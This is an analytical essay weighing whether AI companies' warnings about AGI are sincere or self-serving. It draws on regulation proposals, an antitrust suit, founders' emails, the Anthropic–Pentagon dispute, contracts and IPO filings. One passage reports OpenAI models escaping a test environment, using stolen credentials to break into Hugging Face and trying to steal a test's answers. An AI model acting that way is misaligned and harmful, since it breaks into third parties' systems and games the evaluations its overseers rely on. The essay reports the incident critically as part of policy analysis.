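One can reasonably ask why a worried company doesn't simply stop developing AI. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to competitors, so even a sincere company will want a rule that binds them all. Amodei committed Anthropic to one of his proposals, the embedded evaluators, without waiting for other companies. That makes him more believable, but accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind.

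Six days after the slowdown essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to September 12, but also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

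The lawsuit undercuts Sacks's claim that the companies didn't need an antitrust waiver. He had told them to agree among themselves, and these plaintiffs say that such an agreement is illegal. Amodei had foreseen the problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Several chief executives publicly endorsed the same idea on the same day. They may have made a deal, or three of them may have been responding to a fourth.

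The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warns of danger, saying AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety.

Some supporters of regulation distrust Amodei too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf doesn't think Anthropic should police itself, because it is winning that competition, is preparing to go public and boasts of a $30 trillion potential market. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Both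 writers want stricter rules that the companies don't write, whereas Sacks sees the companies' involvement as a reason for fewer rules.

### Amodei's November plan

On November 30 Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants it to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. He would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and have the government help pace frontier AI development more generally. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

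Sacks again described the calls for regulation as regulatory capture. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules, and Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might just want to "block new competitors". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's appeal had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took the companies at their word. They concluded that the builders do not trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race.

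The plan's audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs, so they would favor large companies unless the law exempted small ones. The wait would mainly affect whoever has the strongest model. If Karpf is right that Anthropic is ahead, the wait would hold Anthropic back and give others time to catch up. It could also protect Anthropic from a competitor that was improving faster. Much would depend on the details, including how much stronger a model must be before the wait applies.

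*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of the House and Senate in January, which could revive stalled AI legislation. A company that wanted to write the rules for its own benefit would publish its ideas just before then, but so would one that was afraid of its own models.

### More rules or fewer?

Sacks's charge conflicts with another common suspicion, that the companies exaggerate AGI and the Chinese threat to escape regulation. The same company can't be using talk of powerful AI as a trick to get more rules and fewer at the same time.

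Much of the conflict between the two critics disappears when we look at each company separately. In March 2025, OpenAI warned of a narrowing lead over China and asked for relief from state bills. The same year, Anthropic backed SB 53 and opposed a ten-year federal block on state AI laws. One critic could be right about OpenAI and the other about Anthropic. The companies' positions also change over time. By late 2026, OpenAI's leaders were asking for limits.

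Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was also defending state AI laws against a federal block. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and that it would override several state laws, including SB 53.

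Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to stop a dangerous model. The court would have to weigh the harm blocking the model would do to its developer, and would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. An Anthropic official later said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

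This draft is better evidence of regulatory capture than anything Sacks cited in 2025, because it shows what Anthropic asked for in private. But it shows the opposite of the plot he described, because Anthropic, the company that warned most about AI, was trying to make its own models harder to block, and loosely supervised audits would be cheap for startups too. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was more afraid of a government that might enforce rules against it alone than of one too weak to enforce them against everyone, and the Pentagon's blacklisting and the June order had given it reason to be.

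A critic could combine the two suspicions by saying that Anthropic wants control, meaning a single federal law that it helped write, strict in some places and lenient in others. That theory fits the record, but it would fit almost any record, since a critic can call support for a strict rule an attack on competitors and support for a lenient one self-protection. It could be tested if Congress takes up a bill that Anthropic didn't draft, such as the FRONTIER Act. If Anthropic supported the bill even though it gave officials real power to block a model and burdened Anthropic more than its competitors, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

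## The case that the companies mean what they say, or say too little

Defenders of the companies point to what company leaders said before they had anything to sell, and to what those leaders wrote in private. The defenders add that Anthropic gave up military business rather than drop two restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models. Some go further and argue that AI companies now have more reason to hide their models' capabilities than to exaggerate them.

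### Before there was money in it

Shane Legg made his best-known forecast before he co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, in 2010. He expected AI to reach human level around 2025 to 2028 and was 90% confident it would do so between 2018 and 2036, as the blogger Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009). In a 2011 interview, which NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates to a year after DeepMind's founding, he gave even odds for 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century. He still gives even odds for 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

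Legg's forecast date stayed the same while he moved from academic research to a startup and then to one of the richest companies in the world. If he were using the forecast to raise money, we would expect the date to change with his need for it. But what he is forecasting may have changed. "Minimal AGI" is his term for an agent that can do the mental work most people typically do, and he expects full AGI three to six years after that. If he meant full AGI in 2009, his forecast is now several years later. He also had some interest in money in 2009, since he was already suggesting an organization that would back promising AGI teams much as a venture capital firm backs startups.

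Sam Altman wrote about the danger of AI in 2015, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He called for regulation in a second post, which a forum user reprinted in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*. OpenAI did not yet exist, so it is hard to read these posts as a way to shield it from competitors.

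But the posts don't support what Altman now says about timing. In 2015 he wrote that it was difficult to have strong opinions about whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away, and he guessed that they were decades off. He made his claims that AGI was imminent, including telling Trump it would arrive during Trump's term, after he had a company to finance. But by then he also had ten more years of evidence, and many people with nothing to sell had shortened their forecasts over the same period.

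### Emails to a donor

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, according to Fortune (2026). He later sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

The earliest example, a message Altman sent Musk in May 2015, matches Altman's posts. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". Since it would happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would support all regulation. A month later he proposed holding back a public letter on regulation until the new lab was under way. Altman seems to have believed what he said about the danger, but also to have considered when saying it would be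 most useful.

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote to Musk that in as little as four years OpenAI's overnight experiments might be large enough to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". The experiments would still need the right algorithm, which he expected to take another two to four years. He also predicted, wrongly in both cases, that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a neural network, by the end of August. In the same email he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million for the hardware alone.

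These emails were private, but Musk was funding OpenAI, so they resemble a funding pitch more than a record of the founders' private beliefs. They show that the founders told a donor roughly what they later told the public. Only if the founders were candid with Musk do the emails rule out the crudest version of the critics' story, in which the founders privately thought AGI was nonsense and made it up for outsiders.

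An email from September 2017 is better evidence because sending it put OpenAI's funding at risk. The founders were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company that he would initially control. Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, objected that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. If they had seen AGI as just a slogan, they would have had little reason to challenge their main donor over who would control it.

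The same email contains some of the best evidence for the other side. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted to be CEO so much, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" If two of his closest colleagues were unsure of his motives, a senator is unlikely to be able to judge them any better.

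The evidence about Brockman is just as mixed. In a January 2018 email about fundraising, he told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that these people had a "very large appetite" for investing. AI Now and Lindsay say that AGI claims are meant to attract such investment. A few months earlier, Brockman had written in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The trial didn't settle what motivated the founders. Fortune reports that the court dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late.

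In 2017 Altman allegedly warned intelligence officials about a secret Chinese AGI project. That July, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper article about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030, and wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and sketched a path for OpenAI from nonprofit to for-profit to "Government project (when: ??)". So the founders were worried about China in private too. But in this exchange they were worried about a plan that Beijing had published, and they were already imagining the government as a future partner.

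### "Pacing the Frontier"

Founders have more to gain from talk of AGI than anyone else at their companies, so their employees' views are a useful check. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

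The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was missing. He also reprinted signers' comments, including one that a marketing department is unlikely to have written. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

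Signing carried little risk for most of these people, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The anonymous signatures are more interesting because those signers gained no public credit. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* shows that 267 of the 1,134 first-day signers withheld their names. They may still own shares, but a government-backed slowdown isn't an obvious way to raise their value.

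The signers are also a small minority. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees each company has on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. Someone who didn't sign may not have heard about it, so we can't tell from these numbers how many employees disagree.

The share who signed at Anthropic, though, was about five times the share at Google. The two companies have fairly similar models, so we might expect similar shares if the models alone had persuaded people to sign. Part of the reason for the gap may be that Anthropic's CEO signed, while Google DeepMind's isn't among the prominent signers that Nolan and Mowshowitz name. Another likely reason is that people who worry about AI prefer to work at Anthropic, the filter that Salvaggio described.

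That filter can't explain why people outside the companies have similar fears. Bengio and Russell had them long before the current boom. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to let AI improve itself and hand over the controls if it weren't clearly aligned, meaning that its goals match what its developers intended. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the signers hadn't gone far enough. Krueger and Soares run or work for organizations that exist because of this danger, so they aren't entirely neutral. But they would succeed most directly by shrinking the AI industry, so they probably aren't trying to promote it.

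### Anthropic's break with the Pentagon

Defenders of the companies put more weight on what happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February and March 2026 than on what the companies say. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, among other things, and wanted permission to use it "for any lawful purpose".

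Pentagon officials say that Anthropic first gave them 25 pages of restrictions. After months of argument, two restrictions were left, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. At a meeting in February, Hegseth told Amodei that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses the missiles it makes.

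On February 26 Amodei published his reasons for refusing. One was that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as Fortune reported. This counts against the view that Anthropic exaggerates to win defense contracts, because its CEO was telling the world's biggest military customer that his product wasn't good enough for a use the customer wanted to keep open.

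The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk to national security. According to Dubach (2026), in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, that label had previously applied only to foreign adversaries such as the Chinese company Huawei. The same evening, Altman announced that OpenAI would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI said it had the same two red lines. Dubach writes that it accepted the Pentagon's deal but kept control over technical safeguards, the choice of model and where the models run. People disagree about how well those safeguards enforce the red lines.

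The government enforced the ban unevenly. By August, Pentagon officials said they had replaced Claude in nearly all the military systems that used it. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1, but a month later it told them to stand by. The National Security Agency kept using Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. One recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

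Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one of them was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The vote was 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

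### What the refusal cost

The direct cost was small. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, and the company's annualized revenue that February was about $14 billion. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full amount in a single year, the contract would have been 1.4% of revenue. Dubach estimates that the government as a whole provided about 2% of that revenue.

The indirect costs could be much larger. Defense contractors had to worry about using Claude at all. The Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year. When a reporter asked in May whether Anthropic could regain the Pentagon's favor, Undersecretary Emil Michael said "not at the Department of War". Some people see the June export order on Anthropic's models as a continuation of the feud, although Froman says in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the cause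 is hotly debated.

Anthropic also gained something by saying no to Hegseth. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to resist the military's pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so admiration from a competitor's staff is valuable. Consumers and European governments may also prefer a company that refused him, although that is harder to measure.

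A loss is evidence of someone's beliefs only if they expected it when they acted. Amodei must have known he could lose the contract, because the Pentagon had given him a deadline. He probably didn't expect a label that no American company had ever received. So we should judge his refusal mostly by the loss of the contract, which his company could afford, though I doubt many contractors of any size would have made the same choice.

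The refusal is good evidence that Amodei cares about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that he will admit his models' limits when doing so is against his interests. It isn't evidence of whether he really expects powerful AI by 2027, because someone who thought AGI was fifty years away could have refused on the same grounds.

### Reasons to say too little

By the summer of 2026, impressive claims could also get a company's product banned, which complicates the critics' assumption that such claims help the company. Anthropic lost several weeks of sales when the export order forced it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nolan reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials had decided that it had similar capabilities. A company that saw this would hesitate to boast about its next model's hacking ability.

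The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to understate what their models can do. If a company says that its model can break into a hospital's network, and the model later does, the hospital's lawyers will quote that statement. Public anger is another reason. The companies need many more data centers, and on July 18 Americans in 42 states protested against data centers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

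A company's own safety rules can create the same incentive. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, until it can build better controls. The company decides for itself whether a model has reached that level, and deciding that one has could be very expensive. In July, OpenAI revealed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it hadn't released, had broken out of a test environment. They reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have crossed the critical threshold, but OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did.

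Altman didn't play down the episode afterward. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused its own model training. But the public didn't know about the unreleased model until it attacked another company. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack quiet, because Hugging Face had also caught the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. An official who relied on OpenAI alone would have learned of the break-in days late.

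The wording of "Pacing the Frontier" is a milder case of understatement. Soares complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, when many signers meant that AI might wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", because plainer language would have attracted fewer signatures. If he is right, the employees are more frightened than their statement suggests.

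After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI still launched Astra in September with talk of an "AGI era". We should expect companies to exaggerate some capabilities and understate others. OpenAI has good reason to boast about how fast its models fill out forms and much less reason to volunteer that they break into other people's computers. An official who discounts every company claim for hype would judge the boasts correctly but badly underestimate the capabilities that companies have reason to play down.

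### Warning while racing

Suppose the leaders of these companies do mean what they say. Sutskever meant it when he promised to solve adversarial examples by the end of August. Legg and Altman had strong views about AGI before they founded their companies, which shows that money didn't create those views. But the industry's leaders were never a random sample of informed people. They started AI companies because they already believed AI would change everything, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence for that belief than it looks.

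The harder question is why people who fear a technology are building it as fast as they can. Nolan reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published research warning that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI that speeds up its own development. In the same research, Anthropic said that Claude was already writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. Amodei then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call for those tools that doesn't commit Anthropic to slow down in the meantime.

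Anthropic had already dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, the same month it refused Hegseth's terms. It kept two promises that put about 2% of its revenue at risk and gave up one that could have made it lose the lead. If the refusal is evidence of what Anthropic believes, so is the decision to drop the pause commitments.

But the second decision doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings are fake. Altman gave Musk the same reasoning in 2015, when he wrote that AI was going to happen anyway and that someone other than Google should get there first. A person can sincerely believe both that AI might kill everyone and that the world is safer if they build it before their rivals do. Every company in the race can believe this about itself, though at most one can be right. The belief is also convenient, because it gives people who fear AI a reason to build it, as they would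 if they were merely ambitious.

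## What the companies asked for and what they received

Outsiders can't be sure what the companies' leaders believe, but much of what the companies asked the government for is on record, as is some of what they received. If claims about AGI win favors, companies that say AGI is close should receive more from the government than companies that say it is further off. Requests that depend on AGI being close should also succeed more often than other requests.

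### Four contracts with the same ceiling

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The CDAO (2025) said it wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which an AI system carries out a series of steps with little supervision. It said that AI helps the military keep its advantage over adversaries and that buying commercial products would speed up adoption, but it didn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI).

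Google and Anthropic got the same contract ceiling. Anthropic had told the White House that spring to expect powerful AI as soon as late 2026, while Google DeepMind's chief had said five to ten years, so the more dramatic forecast didn't earn a larger contract. Years of talk about AGI may still have made the Pentagon want frontier AI in general, in which case Google profited from its competitors' forecasts as well as its own.

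Many of the Pentagon's intended uses were office work. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department saw great value in using language models to summarize emails, contracts and field manuals, and that the Army had already drafted acquisition documents with generative AI. DefenseScoop's coverage of OpenAI's award listed possible uses in human resources, logistics, health records, legal compliance and software development. The agreements also cover intelligence and "warfighting", but officials could want help with any of these tasks without believing in AGI.

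The companies seem to have been paid far less than the contract ceilings. OpenAI's award came a month before the joint announcement, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025) noted that the Pentagon was paying $2 million up front. According to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the government had still obligated, or legally committed, only that amount in the spring of 2026. OpenAI had earned more from a little-known $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defense branch. Poulson adds that the government doesn't have to list agreements like the CDAO's on its main public spending website, and the Pentagon has since expanded OpenAI's contract, so the total may have grown.

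Even the full ceiling would be small for most of these companies. OpenAI's agreement runs for two years, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). If the others have the same term, each company could earn at most $100 million a year on average. That is about 1% of the $9 billion in yearly revenue that Anthropic was projecting at the end of 2025, and about 0.03% of the $350 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2024. The money would have mattered much only for xAI, which reportedly expected revenue of about $500 million in 2025.

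OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. At that rate, it lost as much as the Pentagon's first payment of $2 million about every forty minutes. OpenAI wouldn't make up claims about AGI to get a payment that small.

It might do so to win later work. The prototypes became the basis of the tools the military now uses on its classified networks. The Pentagon later announced classified deals with seven AI companies, as MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* reported. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers inside military units to help staff use its system. A supplier whose engineers work alongside the customer has a good chance of winning the next contract, regardless of its CEO's claims about AGI.

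### Paying the companies for forecasts

The Intercept sued for the contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The documents show that the Pentagon was buying advice as well as software.

All four companies agreed to give feedback on the military's strategy for adopting frontier AI, Biddle reports. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and the Pentagon's future AI plans. They also promised to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and on "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". Google would sometimes brief it on how America's adversaries use AI. The Pentagon had therefore arranged for companies with something to sell to make claims to it about what AI can do, how soon it will advance and what rivals are doing with it, and to comment on how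 it should buy AI.

The contracts also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what could go wrong with their own future models. The reason given in the text is that the companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology. Their forecasts are supposed to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

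Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that this was "a very concerning development". She said the companies' risk forecasts have so far offered little evidence and focused on risks the companies benefit from raising, such as an AI arms race and human extinction. She sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report the risks of their own products, and prefers independent assessments. She also asked whether companies whose models had recently broken into other firms' networks were fit to help design safeguards.

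Those break-ins are also the best argument for asking the companies. Independent testers can't test a model they have never heard of, like the unreleased one that helped attack Hugging Face, or one that is still in training. If the Pentagon waited for outside assessments, it would learn about some dangers months after the developer did.

I think Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest but that the Pentagon should still ask the companies for forecasts. It could ask for dates and probabilities, have another agency score the forecasts, and give more weight to the companies that did well. That wouldn't address her complaint about democracy, because the public can't see classified scores.

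It isn't clear that the Pentagon checked the companies' claims about existing models either. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before making the awards, the CDAO gave an incomplete answer about what the agreements were for. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf says that proper testing usually takes much longer than these awards did, and that the department had recently halved its operational testing office. In the Pentagon's defense, the contracts were for prototypes, and building a prototype is one way to find out whether something works. The Pentagon had also paid only $2 million of a possible $200 million, so it could still withdraw at little cost.

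An updated version of OpenAI's contract includes a request for "minimal refusal rates", meaning that the model should seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the language. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. In either case, someone at the Pentagon was worried that the model would refuse requests, and a company can't resolve that worry by promising AGI.

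### The pitch of 2017

Altman reportedly asked intelligence officials for billions of dollars to match what he said was a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He repeated the claim over time, starting in 2017, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, which summarizes The New Yorker's investigation. The pitch seems to have failed, since Landymore doesn't report that the government paid anything. OpenAI instead raised billions from private investors, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

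The same investigation describes another idea from 2017 that OpenAI staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, then OpenAI's ethics adviser, said Brockman had talked about playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by having them bid for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director before he co-founded Anthropic, described it as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation needs to fund the company. That "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous", he said. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit.

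If these recollections are accurate, OpenAI's leaders discussed using rivalry between governments to raise money. This is stronger evidence of motive than the pitch, because Altman may have believed the rumor he passed on. But OpenAI could have exploited that rivalry without exaggerating, because a government might have good reason to fear a rival that owned OpenAI's technology.

### The letter about tax credits and loans

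Eight years later, OpenAI again cited China in asking for help with its costs. On October 27, 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to the White House about an "electron gap". He said China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and he asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. Officials could check this claim more easily than one about a secret Manhattan Project, because power stations are easy to count. Some of his other claims were harder to check, such as OpenAI's internal estimate that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP growth over three years.

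Lehane's letter is mainly about electricity, factories and jobs for electricians. It mentions AGI only in a sentence about OpenAI's mission. OpenAI would presumably have said more about AGI if it had thought that was the best way to get money from this White House.

He asked the government to extend a tax credit for semiconductor manufacturing to AI servers, AI data centers and parts for the electric grid. He also wanted grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, especially in markets that China was distorting, such as copper, aluminum and rare earths. The tax credit could have been worth far more than OpenAI's Pentagon contract. OpenAI and its partners planned to invest more than $400 billion in data centers over three years, and a credit covering 5% of that would be worth $20 billion, a hundred times the contract's ceiling.

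In early November OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" the company's data-center investments. She later said the word had "muddied the point", and Altman denied that OpenAI wanted a bailout. On November 18 Warren wrote to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, two of Trump's technology advisers, to ask whether they planned a bailout. She suspected OpenAI of entangling itself so deeply with the economy that the government would have to rescue it.

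Warren was right about the tax credit, which Lehane explicitly requested for data centers. She overstated the request for guarantees, because Lehane sought those for companies that make transformers, wire and other components. OpenAI would have benefited from cheaper and quicker supplies, but the government wouldn't have guaranteed its debts. Friar's remark went further than anything in the letter.

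Warren asked about possible plans for a backstop but didn't allege that one existed. OpenAI had a harder time getting money that officials could give on their own than getting them to remove obstacles such as permit delays. The week before, Lehane had already thanked the Department of Energy for simplifying rules on energy construction.

### What investors pay for

Private investors have provided much more money. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). That was 325 times the ceiling on a Pentagon contract. It also put Anthropic's valuation above that of OpenAI, which was valued at $852 billion after raising $122 billion in March, according to youraireference.pages.dev's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). If the companies exaggerate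 their claims to get money, they have the most reason to do so for investors.

Anthropic's annual revenue rate was about $47 billion by then, so investors valued it at roughly 20 times its sales. They might pay that much for any company growing this fast, but they might also be paying for the prospect of AGI, and we can't tell from the price alone how much each contributed. Safe Superintelligence is a clearer example of investors paying for that prospect, because it had a $30 billion valuation and no product, but it is a much smaller one.

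Anthropic's S-1, published on October 26, 2026, helps a little. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. SpaceX, which makes Grok, went public in June, and OpenAI is likely to follow in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

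In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because a company can get into legal trouble for omitting a danger it knows about but very rarely for listing one that never happens, so its lawyers include nearly everything. The filing's list of risks runs to 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) and ranges from the company's conflict with the Trump administration to AI systems acting on their own (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks*, 2026).

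Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing and tries to sound as normal as possible. He thinks it is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic's warnings were meant to impress investors, this was the place to emphasize them. Anthropic seems to have judged that investors would rather not hear too much about extinction, which counts against the view that the warnings are an advertisement.

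The filing does make a bold claim about the future, though. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means repeatedly using AI to build better AI. He says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Anthropic would be reckless to put that in a document it could be sued over if it didn't believe it. But the plan has no deadline, so it doesn't commit Anthropic to powerful AI by 2027 or any other date.

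Six weeks before the filing, Amodei had written that companies must improve their models more slowly. Investors might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic wants to race or slow down. It could want both if it races mainly because it fears losing, since an industry-wide slowdown would hold back its competitors too. Anthropic told investors as much, according to Mowshowitz. It will accept evaluators even if its competitors don't, but the rest of the plan to slow down has to cover the whole industry.

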